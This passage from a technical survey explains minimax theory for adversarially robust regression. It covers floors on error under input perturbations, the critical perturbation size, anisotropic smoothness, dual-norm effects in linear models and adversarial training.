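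The plug-in had the lowest risk. The only numerical results in the text are for the cone with 200 observations, where the risk was 0.0273 for the baseline, 0.0271 for ridge and 0.0221 for the plug-in, each with a standard error of 0.001. The plug-in's risk was about 19% lower than the baseline's, a difference well beyond chance, while ridge had no detectable effect. Peng and Yang explain that the ridge penalty flattens each local plane but does not control how much the fit changes from one point to the next, which an adversary can exploit.

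Both the preprint and the accepted version give these numbers for r = 0.5, although the experiments stop at r = 0.1. The intended value may be 0.05, but even then the figures cannot be sup-norm risks, because no estimator can have a sup-norm risk below the floor, which for the cone is 0.071 at r = 0.05 and 0.354 at r = 0.5. Checking only 100 points could miss the worst error, but even at a typical point the cone's value changes by 0.05 within the allowed shifts. Peng and Yang may have averaged or squared the errors. The ranking of the three methods is still informative, but the numbers do not show how close the plug-in comes to the floor.

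The advantage on the cone probably comes from reducing the effect of noise in f̂ rather than from correcting for the shape of f. In sup-norm, the true cone is already an optimal predictor because its worst error equals the floor, so the midpoint step would gain nothing if f̂ were exact. If a noisy f̂ is too high at some points of x' − Δ and too low at others, its maximum rises and its minimum falls, and the two errors partly cancel in the midpoint.

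Narrow windows may have made this effect larger. Up to logarithmic factors, sup-norm theory calls for a window width of n^(−1/4) for the cone and n^(−1/3) for case 1, but the widths used were n^(−1/3) and n^(−1/2.5), which shrink faster. In case 1 with 200 observations, the width is about 0.12, so each local plane is fitted to roughly ten observations. A baseline with wider windows might have had less noise for the plug-in to remove.

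Peng and Yang also compare the shapes of the risk curves with the theory. In case 1 the risk rises steeply at first and then more slowly, as a term of order √r would. In case 2 it rises roughly in a straight line, as a term of order r would. Because the scale of the plotted risk is unclear, this agreement only weakly supports the exponents.

Cases 3 and 4 use the same function and differ only in the direction of the larger shifts. The risk was higher when the larger shifts were along the first coordinate, where the function varies more. The floor is also higher in that case, by a factor of about three at r = 0.05.

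## Does the same sum hold for average error, and when does more data stop helping?

Average error leads to the same kind of sum, though so far only for particular classes of functions. In their 2025 paper, Peng and Yang proved that for functions of Hölder smoothness β in d dimensions, the minimax adversarial L_q risk is of order

r^(q·min(1, β)) + n^(−qβ/(2β+d))

for every finite q ≥ 1. The first term is the order of the largest floor in the class, and the second is the ordinary minimax risk. For squared error with β = 1 and d = 2, the sum is r² + n^(−1/2). Peng and Yang later used the squared-error case as a benchmark for estimators that fit the training data exactly.

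Taking the q-th root of each term puts the error on the same scale as f. The sum is then r^min(1, β) + n^(−β/(2β+d)). The first term, the floor, has the same order as in the sup-norm rate. The second term, the estimation error, has n in place of n/log n because the error is averaged over inputs.

The average-error theorem uses the same assumptions on the noise, the density of X and the derivatives of f as the sup-norm rate in the same paper. Its proof uses smoothness to bound both terms, so the theorem does not extend to arbitrary classes, unlike Peng and Yang's general sup-norm theorem.

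### Which attacks the theorem covers

As with that sup-norm rate, the perturbation set may differ between inputs, but there must be one fixed direction in which the adversary can always shift. More precisely, the line through x in that direction must meet A(x) in a segment that runs from c₁r behind x to c₂r ahead of it, cut short only by the edge of the cube. The constants c₁ and c₂ lie between 0 and 1 and do not depend on x. Every l_p ball meets the condition along each coordinate axis. A short line segment can also meet it, as do many non-convex sets. The definition as written allows both constants to be zero, but then the lower bound can fail, so at least one must be positive.

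Only the lower bound uses this condition. The upper bound holds for every attack with shifts of at most r, because taking options away from the adversary never raises the risk. The lower bound requires that the adversary can do damage at a good share of inputs. The value of r alone does not guarantee this, because r is the largest shift anywhere. Suppose the adversary can move only inputs below 0.01, by up to 0.1. Then r = 0.1, but 99% of uniformly distributed inputs are safe. If f(x) = x, the average squared floor is at most 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, a hundredth of r², whereas under the sup-norm a few vulnerable inputs are enough to cause the full error.

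### Why ordinary accuracy is not enough

Unlike a good sup-norm rate, a good average rate may not survive an attack. In the earlier example with f = 0 and r = exp(−n), the predictor that returns 1 at about exp(n) points and 0 elsewhere has an adversarial L_2 risk of 1. For β = 1 the floor term in the theorem is only exp(−2n), so almost all of this error comes from the predictor. The midpoint formula would not fix this, because every perturbation set contains points where the estimate is 0 and points where it is 1. The plug-in would therefore return 1/2 everywhere and have a squared error of 1/4.

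To see what an estimator needs instead, split the error at an altered input:

g(x') − f(x) = [g(x') − f(x')] + [f(x') − f(x)].

For q ≥ 1, the q-th power of a sum of two sizes is at most 2^(q−1) times the sum of their q-th powers. Taking the worst x' in each part and averaging over inputs gives

adversarial L_q risk ≤ 2^(q−1) × (local uniform error of g + average largest change in f),

where both quantities on the right involve q-th powers. The change in f does not depend on the estimator. The smoothness bounds behind the sup-norm floor limit it to order r^(q·min(1, β)), the first term of the theorem.

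The remaining step is to find an estimator with a small local uniform error. It has to be accurate at every point the adversary can reach from a typical input, but it need not be accurate over the whole cube at once.

### An estimator made of pieces

Peng and Yang adapt local polynomial regression, which fits a separate polynomial to the observations near each point of interest. The usual version makes a new fit for every x. Theirs makes a limited number of fits and reuses them:

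1. Choose a window width h of the order of the larger of r and n^(−1/(2β+d)).
2. Cut the cube into M^d equal cells, with M of order 1/h, and mark the centre of each cell.
3. At each centre, fit a polynomial by weighted least squares to the observations within distance h. Its degree must be at least the largest whole number strictly below β. For β up to 1, a constant is enough, and the fit is a weighted average.
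4. If the observations near a centre barely determine the polynomial, add a small positive number to the diagonal of the least-squares matrix to stabilise it. If the window contains no observations, use zero.
5. When an input x' arrives, find its cell and evaluate that cell's polynomial at x'.

Step 4 matters because the risk is an average over all possible training samples, including the rare ones that leave a window nearly empty. Without the correction, such a sample could produce enormous predictions and inflate the average.

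As in the sup-norm case, the fit in each cell misses variation in f of order h^β, and noise adds an error of about 1/√(nh^d). From any one input, an adversary can reach at most (2rM + 2)^d cells and pick the worst, which multiplies the noise error by roughly the square root of the logarithm of the number of cells within reach. Since h is at least of order r and M is of order 1/h, that number stays bounded as n grows, and so does the extra factor. The sup-norm rate has a logarithm because the sup-norm takes the worst error over all M^d cells.

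For example, let d = 2, β = 1, n = 10,000 and r = 0.04. Setting all constants to 1 gives h = 0.1 and a grid of 100 cells. With uniform inputs, a window away from the edges holds about 314 observations. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the unweighted average of these observations has a standard error of about 0.011. The adversary can reach at most four cells from any input. If the errors in different cells were independent and normal, the largest of four would average about one standard deviation, compared with about 2.5 for the largest of 100.

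When r is below n^(−1/(2β+d)), the window has its ordinary width, and the two errors balance at n^(−β/(2β+d)). When r is larger, the window widens to about r. The polynomial then misses variation of order r^β, which is at most the order of the floor.

Peng and Yang's bound suggests that the wider window, which they present as a way to improve robustness, is not needed to achieve the same rate. With the ordinary width h, the number of reachable cells grows like (r/h)^d, so the noise error increases by a factor of about √log(r/h), but the floor term is large enough that this does not change the rate. The ordinary width is therefore useful to a learner who does not know r.

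### Why no estimator can do better

To match this upper bound, Peng and Yang had to find a function that forces an error of order r^min(1, β) at typical inputs. The standard way to prove a lower bound in nonparametric regression is to start from f = 0 and add many small bumps, with height of order n^(−β/(2β+d)), so that one cannot tell from the data which bumps are present. This family cannot produce the floor term, because a predictor that always returns 0 is unaffected by attacks and its error never exceeds the height of a bump.

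The square root is no better as a starting point, even though its sup-norm floor has the worst possible order for β = 1/2. The function is steep only near zero, where few inputs fall. If X is uniform between 0 and 1 and shifts are at most 0.02, the predictor g = f has an average squared error of about 0.0007, far below the theorem's floor term r^(2β), which is 0.02.

For β up to 1, Peng and Yang therefore repeat the steep part across the whole cube. Their base function depends only on the first coordinate and has a period of 8r. In each period it stays at zero for a length of 2r, rises like the β-th power of the distance, stays at its maximum for 2r, and falls the same way it rose. They plot an example with β = 1/2 and r = 0.02, in which six humps, each 0.2 high, fill the interval from 0 to 0.96. Because the steep parts recur every 8r, a fixed share of inputs lies close to one however small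 r is.

The argument used for the jump also gives a lower bound on the squared error in this example. The adversary can reach s from both s − r and s + r, so the squared errors of any prediction at s add up to at least half of (f(s + r) − f(s − r))². Averaging over s gives a floor of at least a quarter of the integral of (f(s + r) − f(s − r))². For the six humps this bound is 0.0032, more than four times the error of the true function for √x. The ratio grows as r shrinks, because the floor for the humps falls in proportion to r, while the error for √x falls almost as fast as r².

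When β is above 1, the class bounds the slope, so a function cannot concentrate its steepness near a few points. A single function that rises smoothly across the interval, with a short flat stretch at each end, is then enough. Its slope exceeds a fixed constant on a fixed share of inputs, and on those inputs a shift of order r changes f by order r.

Peng and Yang's general argument, which works for every q, uses the flat stretches. As in the comparison with TRADES, it bounds the adversarial error of a predictor g from below by g's ordinary error and by half the typical spread of g's outputs within a perturbation set. A predictor could keep this spread small by ignoring the humps, but then its ordinary error would be of order r^β. If it follows the humps closely, its outputs vary nearly as much as f does, which the adversary can exploit.

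If each hump ended in a sharp point instead of a flat top, a predictor g might avoid this dilemma by cutting off the points, which would reduce its largest values while keeping it very close to f on average. A flat top has length 2r, so cutting it off adds to the ordinary error over that whole stretch. Similarly, raising the smallest values adds to the ordinary error over the flat stretches at the bottom.

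Peng and Yang then add small bumps to the base function and show that no estimator can reliably identify the resulting function from the data. A shorter argument is enough to get the order of the risk. The minimax adversarial risk is at least the floor term, because of the base function alone, and at least the ordinary minimax risk, so it is again at least half their sum.

In the case β > 1, one line of the printed proof multiplies r by the smaller of c₁ and c₂, which makes the bound zero for an adversary who can push inputs only upwards. Replacing the smaller constant with c₁ + c₂, which is the length of the whole segment divided by r, fixes the error.

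### The same rate for Sobolev functions

A Hölder condition limits how fast a function changes at every point. Sobolev classes only limit this on average. For a whole number s, a function belongs to a Sobolev class of smoothness s if the squares of the function and of its derivatives up to order s have integrals below a fixed bound. A definition based on the function's frequencies extends this to fractional s. Hou and colleagues proved that for squared error and shifts within a Euclidean ball of radius r, the minimax adversarial risk over such a class is of order

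r^(2·min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

This is the Hölder rate for q = 2 with s in place of β, but it applies to rougher functions. For instance, the jump from 0 to 1 belongs to Sobolev classes with s below 1/2 but to no Hölder class. As s approaches 1/2, the floor term r^(2s) approaches r, which is the average squared floor found earlier for the jump.

When s is at most d/2, the class contains functions with a spike that rises without limit near a single point. Their sup-norm floor is infinite. The true function's average squared risk is also infinite, because the adversary can move every input within distance r of the spike onto it. The average floor is still finite, because a predictor can flatten the spike, which causes error only at the few inputs near it.

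Peng and Yang's split is no help here, because the largest change in f within a perturbation set may be infinite. Hou and colleagues instead separate the error into the ordinary error of g and the change in g:

adversarial risk ≤ 2 × (ordinary squared error of g) + 2 × (average largest squared change in g).

This split relates the adversarial risk to the TRADES objective. It shows that a predictor can also be robust by being accurate on average and varying little within each perturbation set. The predictor with exp(n) bad points meets only the first requirement.

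If s is above d/2, the estimator starts from kernel ridge regression, which fits the data with a penalty on roughness. Hou and colleagues then replace the fit with the function in the Sobolev class that is closest to it in average squared distance. Because the class is convex and contains f, this step never moves the estimate farther from f. It also makes the estimate as smooth as the functions in the class.

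In one dimension with s ≥ 1, this smoothness limits how much perturbations can change g on average. The change g(x') − g(x) is the integral of the slope of g between the two points. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its square is at most r times the integral of the squared slope over the perturbation set. When we average over a uniform X, the slope at each point t contributes only for inputs within r of t, an interval of length at most 2r. The average squared change is therefore at most 2r² times the integral of the squared slope, which the class bounds.

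If s is at most d/2, functions in the class can have spikes, so the estimator needs another step. Hou and colleagues filter out all frequencies above 1/r, which removes detail on scales much finer than r. The filter changes the estimate by a squared amount of order at most r^(2s). This is no more than the order of the floor when s is at most 1, and it is smaller still for larger s. After filtering, the largest squared change within distance r is, on average, of order r^(2·min(1, s)).

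For the lower bound, Hou and colleagues reuse the 2025 base functions and the shorter argument that needs no bumps. Their printed function for s > 1 jumps to zero near the end of the interval, which would exclude it from the class. Peng and Yang's version avoids this problem by staying at its highest value there.

### The critical perturbation size

The two terms of the sum are equal when r^min(1, β) = n^(−β/(2β+d)). Solving for r gives the critical perturbation size,

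r = n^(−β/(min(1, β)(2β+d))).

The critical perturbation size is the same for absolute and squared error because the exponent q cancels. It is n^(−1/(2β+d)), the ordinary window width, for β up to 1, and n^(−β/(2β+d)), the ordinary estimation error, for β above 1. Perturbations below the critical size do not change the order of the best achievable error, while above it the floor determines that order.

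The table sets all constants to 1.

| Dimension d | Smoothness β | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 | n = 100,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.046 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.046 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 0.433 | 0.285 | 0.187 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.464 | 0.316 | 0.215 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.268 | 0.139 | 0.072 |

For any fixed n and d, the critical size is largest at β = 1. With n = 10,000, d = 2 and r = 0.05, raising β from 1/2 to 1 cuts the estimation error from 0.215 to 0.1 and the floor from 0.224 to 0.05. The floor falls faster, so a larger shift is needed to make it dominate. Once β passes 1, the floor stays at r while the estimation error keeps falling, so a smaller shift is enough for the floor to exceed the estimation error. Peng and Yang describe the same peak, but they write that the floor term falls more slowly than the estimation error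 below β = 1, which contradicts their formula. The critical sizes for β = 1/2 and β = 2 are equal in two dimensions only by coincidence, and they differ when d = 10.

The critical size shrinks as n grows, so an adversary with a fixed r may leave the order of the error unchanged when n is small but dominate the error when n is large. More data still lowers the error bound, but the adversary accounts for a larger share of it.

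### How much data is enough

For a fixed r, the two terms are equal at

n = r^(−min(1, β)(2β+d)/β).

With β = 1, this sample size is r^(−(d+2)). For r = 0.05, it is 20⁴ = 160,000 observations in two dimensions and 20¹², or about 4 × 10¹⁵, in ten. Beyond that size, more data no longer improve the order of the error. The next table gives the squared-error sum for β = 1 and r = 0.05, again with constants of 1. The floor term is 0.0025 throughout.

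| Observations n | Estimation term, d = 2 | Sum, d = 2 | Estimation term, d = 10 | Sum, d = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0125 | 0.215 | 0.218 |
| 160,000 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
| 16,000,000 | 0.00025 | 0.00275 | 0.063 | 0.066 |

In two dimensions, going from 10,000 to 160,000 observations cuts the sum by 60%. After that, unlimited data can at most halve it, and 16 million observations achieve most of that gain. In ten dimensions, the estimation term is still about 25 times the floor at 16 million observations, so a learner with any realistic amount of data would gain more from further observations than from a weaker adversary.

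Greater smoothness and a larger r each lower the turning point. For d = 10 and r = 0.05, raising β from 1 to 2 lowers it from 4 × 10¹⁵ to 20⁷, or about 1.3 billion. If the adversary can instead move each of the ten coordinates by 0.05, r rises to 0.05√10, or about 0.16, and the turning point for β = 1 falls to about 4 billion.

These sample sizes depend heavily on constants that the theorem does not specify. For β = 1 and d = 2, if the estimation error before squaring is twice as large as assumed, the turning point rises from 160,000 to about 2.6 million. If the error is half as large, the turning point falls to 10,000. In ten dimensions, the same factor of two changes the turning point by a factor of 4,096.

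The sup-norm theory is more precise because it gives the exact limit of the plug-in estimator's risk. For average error, the split alone can inflate the upper bound by a factor of 2^(q−1), so the bound for squared error can be twice the floor even when f is known exactly. The lower bound is even looser. For the six-hump function at r = 0.02, the constants in the published proof give a lower bound of only about 0.00004 on the squared error, while the direct calculation shows that the error is at least 0.0032. An estimator can therefore have the best possible L_q rate and still have an error that levels off at several times the smallest achievable value.

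## How does the shape of the perturbation set change the floor?

The rates for Hölder functions depend on the perturbation set only through its size r. An adversary who can shift inputs along only one line can therefore force an error of the same order as one who can shift them equally far in every direction. Shape matters much more when functions are rougher in some directions than in others, or when there are many inputs.

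### Why a line can do as much harm as a ball

For β up to 1, the earlier upper bound on the sup-norm floor is half of C·D^β, where C is the Hölder constant and D is the diameter of Δ, and some function in the class always reaches it. This function varies only along the direction of the line through the two farthest points of Δ. It is zero up to some position in that direction, then rises as C times the β-th power of the distance past that position. The class contains such a function for every direction, so all sets with the same diameter have the same largest sup-norm floor, as long as they are small enough to fit inside the cube.

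For example, suppose that three adversaries in two dimensions can each shift inputs by up to 0.02. The first can shift them only along the first axis, the second along either axis but not both at once, and the third in any direction. Their perturbation sets are a segment, a cross and a disc, all with diameter 0.04, and with β = 1 and C = 1 the largest floor is 0.02 for each. If an adversary can shift both coordinates by up to 0.02 at once, the set is a square with diameter 0.057, and the largest floor rises to 0.028.

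For the function above, the adversary needs only the two ends of the segment. Peng and Yang assume for their sup-norm rate that Δ contains the whole segment between its two farthest points, but the half-spread formula uses only the largest and smallest values of f, which this function takes at the ends. For f(x) = x, an adversary who either leaves an input alone or adds exactly 0.04 forces the same error of 0.02 as one who may add any amount from 0 to 0.04.

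These floors apply to the worst function in the class. A particular function may be safe if the adversary cannot shift inputs in the directions in which the function varies, but for every direction the class contains an equally vulnerable function.

### What a fixed dimension hides

Peng and Yang measure the size of an l_p ball by its radius ρ and conclude that p does not affect the rate. This is correct up to constants when the dimension d is fixed. For p up to 2, r equals ρ, but for larger p it is ρ·d^(1/2 − 1/p), which becomes ρ√d for an l_∞ ball.

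This factor is large in high dimensions. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, each between 0 and 1, and a common test allows the adversary to change every input by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. The adversary can therefore move the image a Euclidean distance of up to 0.031 × √3072, or about 1.74. That is about 55 times as far as an l_2 ball of radius 0.031 allows, so for β = 1 the largest floor is also about 55 times as high.

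The sum of all inputs divided by √d, for example, reaches the higher floor. Its steepest slope is 1, the same as for f(x) = x₁. If the adversary raises every input by 8/255, this scaled sum changes by 1.74 and x₁ changes by 0.031.

The factor √d also depends on how the class measures distance. If the smoothness condition used the largest change in any coordinate instead of Euclidean distance, the scaled sum would have a smoothness constant of √d, so a class with a fixed constant would exclude it in high dimensions. The largest floor under an l_∞ attack would then be of order ρ^β, regardless of d. Having many coordinates therefore makes an l_∞ attack more harmful only if the class allows f to respond to the combined effect of many small changes.

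### Rougher in some directions than in others

To study direction, Peng and Yang use an anisotropic Hölder class, in which each coordinate has its own exponent β_i, at most 1. The class contains every f with

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ L₁|x₁ − z₁|^β₁ + … + L_d|x_d − z_d|^β_d.

Let r_i be the width of Δ along coordinate i, meaning the largest difference in that coordinate between two of its shifts. Under the same conditions on the data as before, the minimax adversarial sup-norm risk is of order

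(log n / n)^(β̄/(2β̄+d)) + the largest of r₁^β₁, …, r_d^β_d,

where β̄ is the harmonic mean of the exponents, d/(1/β₁ + … + 1/β_d). The formula in the preprint has a misprint: the numerator of the first exponent contains the whole list of smoothness values instead of β̄. The proof in the appendix has the correct version.

The floor term follows from the half-spread formula. Within x' − Δ, coordinate i varies by at most r_i, so the floor is at most half the sum of the terms L_i·r_i^β_i. The function L_j·x_j^β_j, where j is the coordinate with the largest r_j^β_j, shows that the floor can be of the same order as the largest term. Here too, a line can be as harmful as a solid shape. If Δ is a box, a function that is additive in the coordinates can vary by the full sum, and it varies by just as much if Δ is only the diagonal between two opposite corners.

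The harmonic mean comes from choosing a different window width for each coordinate. Suppose the learner wants an error of e. Along coordinate i the window can be about e^(1/β_i) wide before f varies by more than e. The window's volume is the product of these widths, e^(d/β̄), so it holds about n·e^(d/β̄) observations. Noise contributes an error of about √(log n / (n·e^(d/β̄))), and setting this equal to e gives the first term of the rate.

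The harmonic mean of β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 1/3 is 1/2, so a two-coordinate class with these values has the same estimation term as an isotropic class with β = 1/2, but the floors differ greatly. The table gives the floor term when the adversary can alter one coordinate and the width is 0.01, with all constants set to 1. It also gives the critical width at n = 100,000,000, where the estimation term is 0.075.

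| Smoothness of the two coordinates | Altered coordinate | Floor term at width 0.01 | Critical width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 1/3 | first | 0.01 | 0.075 |
| 1 and 1/3 | second | 0.22 | 0.0004 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | either | 0.10 | 0.006 |

Along each axis, the critical width is the learner's window width. In this example, a shift on the rough axis becomes the main source of error at less than a hundredth of the width needed on the smooth axis. Protecting the second measurement from tampering therefore matters far more than protecting the first.

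Peng and Yang make a similar comparison for an adversary who can shift only the first coordinate, by up to q, where β₁ is above β̄. They give the anisotropic rate as q^β₁ whenever q is at least of order (log n / n)^(1/(2β̄+d)). That condition is too weak, because the estimation term can be larger than q^β₁. In the first row of the table, the estimation term is 0.075 and the floor term is 0.01. The anisotropic class still has the lower total risk, 0.085 against 0.175, but this is about a twofold advantage, much smaller than the tenfold gap between the floor terms.

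The theorem also depends on the choice of coordinates. The function |x₁ − x₂|^(1/3) is rough along both axes but constant along the diagonal, so an adversary who shifts both coordinates equally does no harm. The conditions defining the class apply to one coordinate at a time, so they don't account for this. For average error, Peng and Yang remark that direction may matter under such smoothness conditions, but they do not prove a rate.

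### Linear functions and the dual norm

For a linear function, the effect of the perturbation set's shape can be computed exactly. Let the true function be f(x) = θ·x, and let the adversary add to x any shift δ whose norm is at most ρ. This changes f(x) by θ·δ. The largest value of θ·δ over shifts of norm 1 is called the dual norm of θ, so the adversary can change f(x) by up to ρ times the dual norm.

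For an l_2 attack, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of θ. For an l_∞ attack, it is the sum of the absolute coefficients, because the adversary can move every coordinate by ρ in the direction that raises the prediction. For an l_1 attack, it is the largest absolute coefficient, because the adversary does best by putting the whole perturbation into the coordinate with that coefficient. If inputs can lie anywhere, the half-spread is ρ times the dual norm at every x', so this product is the sup-norm floor and the true function is optimal.

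Under average squared error the learner may do better with other coefficients. Let the predictor be w·x'. At the altered input x + δ its error is (w − θ)·x + w·δ, and the adversary chooses δ so that the two parts have the same sign. The absolute error is then |(w − θ)·x| plus ρ times the dual norm of w. If the inputs are independent standard normal variables, squaring and averaging gives

risk of w = a² + 2cab + b²,

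where a is the Euclidean length of w − θ, b is ρ times the dual norm of w, and c = √(2/π), about 0.798, is the average absolute value of a standard normal variable. The term a² is the ordinary squared error and b² is the squared effect of the shift. Since 2ab is at most a² + b², the risk is always between a² + b² and 1.8 times that sum.

### Three ranges of an l_2 attack

Under an l_2 attack of size r, let R be the length of θ. Any part of w at right angles to θ lengthens both w and w − θ, so the best w is tθ for some t between 0 and 1. Its risk is

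R² × [(1 − t)² + 2cr·t(1 − t) + r²t²].

Starting from t = 1, reducing t by a small amount s lowers the last term by about 2r²s but raises the middle term by about 2crs. Shrinking the coefficients therefore pays only if r exceeds c. Starting from t = 0, raising t by s lowers the first term by about 2s and raises the middle term by 2crs, which pays only if r is below 1/c. The smallest risk of any linear predictor is thus:

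- r²R² for r up to √(2/π), about 0.80, with the true coefficients;
- R² × r²(1 − c²)/(1 − 2cr + r²) between the two thresholds, with t = (1 − cr)/(1 − 2cr + r²);
- R² for r from √(π/2), about 1.25, with the predictor that always returns zero.

| r | Best t | Smallest linear risk ÷ R² | Risk of the true coefficients ÷ R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
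| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.27 | 0.97 | 1.21 |
| 1.3 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.69 |

Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020) derived the same thresholds and formulas in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, and simulations with 10 inputs and 10,000 observations matched their curve. They also analyzed correlated inputs with unequal variances. In that case, the best predictor shrinks the coefficients most in directions where the inputs vary least, as ridge regression does. If θ points along a direction in which the inputs have a standard deviation of 0.1, both thresholds are a tenth as large.

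The thresholds do not depend on the number of inputs, d, because θ·x has standard deviation R in any dimension and the adversary can put the whole shift in the direction of θ. But a typical standard normal input has length √d, which is about 55 for 3,072 inputs. An adversary who can move each of these input vectors by 2.3% of its length therefore makes every linear predictor no better than the constant zero.

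Xing and colleagues minimise over linear predictors only, and for large r a non-linear predictor does slightly better. One such predictor moves θ·x' towards zero by rR, or returns zero if that would cross zero. Its worst error is |θ·x| or 2rR, whichever is smaller, while the constant zero always has the error |θ·x|. At r = 1.25 this lowers the risk from R² to about 0.98R². For small r, no predictor can do much better than the best linear one. If the adversary shifts inputs by r along θ, forwards or backwards at random, even the best predictor has a risk of at least 0.99r²R² at r = 0.1.

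The first threshold also depends on what the adversary knows. If it sees the noisy outcome Y before acting, the ordinary error in the formula includes the noise variance σ², so a becomes √(‖w − θ‖² + σ²). Shrinking slightly then barely changes a but reduces b in proportion to the shrinkage, so shrinking helps for every r above zero.

### Learning the robust coefficients

Xing and colleagues also determined how fast a learner can estimate the best robust coefficients. When d is small compared with n, the minimax squared error for the coefficient vector is of order

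d(σ² + R²)/n,

where R now bounds the length of θ. Without noise, least squares would recover θ exactly from d observations, yet the term dR²/n remains. The best shrinkage depends on the variances and correlations of the inputs, which the learner has to estimate as well. Inputs without outcomes help with this, and n₁ of them reduce the second term to dR²/(n + n₁). The lower bound takes the worst case over attack sizes. For r below the first threshold, the best robust coefficients are θ itself, so a learner without noise faces no such difficulty.

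If only s coefficients are non-zero, the noise term falls to order sσ²·log(d/s)/n. The other term also falls if the correlation between two inputs fades as they get farther apart in the list. In one simulation with 300 inputs, 200 observations and ten non-zero coefficients, the smallest possible risk at r = 0.5 was 0.25. A plug-in estimator had a risk of 6.11 when based on least squares and 0.75 when based on the lasso, a method that penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and sets many coefficients to zero.

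A small error in the coefficients increases the risk more under attack. If R = 1 and the estimated coefficients are off by a = 0.03, the ordinary squared error is 0.0009. At r = 0.5 the cross term 2cab adds about 0.024, so the excess adversarial risk is about 27 times as large. The excess adversarial risk also shrinks only in proportion to a, while the ordinary squared error shrinks in proportion to a².

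### Many small coefficients or a few large ones

An l_2 attack of a given size does the same harm however many coefficients make up R, but the harm from other l_p attacks depends on that number. If θ has length R and s equal non-zero coefficients, its dual norm under an l_p attack is R·s^(1/2 − 1/p). By symmetry, the best linear predictor still has the form tθ, so the three ranges apply with ρ·s^(1/2 − 1/p) in place of r. The table gives the smallest linear risk, divided by R², for 3,072 inputs.

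| Non-zero coefficients | l_1 attack, radius 0.5 | l_2 attack, radius 0.5 | l_∞ attack, radius 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.098 |
| 1,000 | 0.00025 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| 3,072 | 0.00008 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The l_∞ attack has r = 1.74 in every row. When one input determines the outcome, almost all of that distance falls on inputs the predictor ignores, but when all inputs matter equally, no linear predictor beats the constant zero. The l_1 attack instead causes more error when one input determines the outcome, because the adversary can concentrate the perturbation on the input with the large coefficient. It gains little when every coefficient is small. Real pixels are strongly correlated, so the table can't be used to predict the error of image models.

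Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, obtained the same dependence on s and p up to constants. Their analysis covers any attack norm and any covariance matrix, and assumes the adversary sees Y. They proved that the w that minimises the ordinary squared error plus ρ² times the squared dual norm of w is optimal within a constant factor.

This can be very different from scaling θ down. In one of their examples, the k-th coefficient is 1/k and the attack is l_∞. With d = 1,000,000 standard normal inputs, the absolute values of the coefficients add up to about 14.4, but θ has length only 1.28. If ρ = 1/log d, about 0.072, the true coefficients have a risk of 1.09. By the risk formula above, keeping only the 40 largest coefficients reduces it to 0.20. The many small coefficients contribute little to accuracy, but the adversary can exploit all of them at once. If d grows and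 ρ stays equal to 1/log d, the smallest achievable risk tends to zero while the risk of the true coefficients does not. In sup-norm, by contrast, the true function's error is at most twice the floor.

Unequal variances have a similar effect under l_2 attacks. Suppose every coefficient is 1 and the variance of the k-th input is 1/k². Keeping only the first K coefficients leaves out variation of about 1/K and lets the adversary cause a squared shift of r²K. These are equal at K = 1/r, where the risk is of order r. Using all d true coefficients gives a risk of r²d, which grows without limit as d increases. Dohmatob and Scetbon show that when variances and coefficients follow power laws, the true coefficients stay close to optimal only if the squared coefficients fall faster than 1/k.

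### Training against l_∞ attacks

Adversarial training fits a predictor to the worst allowed alterations of the training inputs. For a linear predictor and an l_∞ attack of radius ρ, it minimises the average over the training pairs of

(|Y − w·X| + ρ × the sum of the absolute coefficients of w)².

The sum of absolute coefficients is also the lasso's penalty. Accordingly, *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) showed that l_∞ adversarial attacks yield sparse solutions under this objective.

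The method can therefore be useful even when nobody attacks. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) bounds the method's prediction error when the training radius exceeds three times a certain ratio. The numerator is found by multiplying each input's values by the noise, summing over the observations, and taking the largest absolute sum across inputs. The denominator is the sum of the absolute noise values. Doubling the noise doubles both, so the learner can choose the radius without knowing the noise level. For standard normal inputs and normal noise, the threshold is roughly 3√(π·log d / n), or about 0.15 with d = 3,072 inputs and n = 10,000 observations. This is nearly five times 8/255, so the radius that secures the bound may be far from the radius of any real attack.

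*High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression* (2024) proves that l_∞ adversarial training has prediction error of order s·log d / n when s coefficients are non-zero. No estimator can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. The proof requires a restricted eigenvalue condition, which roughly means that no combination of a few inputs nearly cancels out in the data. Both results concern accuracy on unaltered inputs, so they show that l_∞ training is a good way to find sparse coefficients but do not bound the excess adversarial risk.

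### Altering a few inputs without limit

In an l_0 attack, the adversary may change up to k inputs by any amount. If inputs can lie anywhere, r is infinite, and so is the adversarial risk of any linear predictor with a non-zero coefficient, even for k = 1. Other predictors can tolerate much larger k.

Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2022), in *Binary Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attacks for General Noise Distribution*, studied how well a classifier can predict a label that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The classifier receives d measurements, each equal to the label times c/√d plus independent noise, where c is a fixed positive constant. Each measurement is almost uninformative, but together they predict the label with a fixed error rate, which is about 16% for standard normal noise and c = 1. As d grows, an adversary who can alter k measurements does not raise the best achievable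 error rate if k is below $d^a$ for some a < 1/2. If k is above $d^b$ for some b > 1/2, no classifier does better than guessing. The theorem does not settle what happens when k is close to √d.

The classifier that withstands the smaller attacks first computes how strongly each measurement favours one label over the other. It then discards the k highest and k lowest of these scores and adds up the rest. An altered measurement either gets an extreme score, which the classifier discards, or gets one in the normal range. Scores in that range are of order 1/√d, apart from logarithmic factors, so k altered measurements can change the total by only about k/√d.

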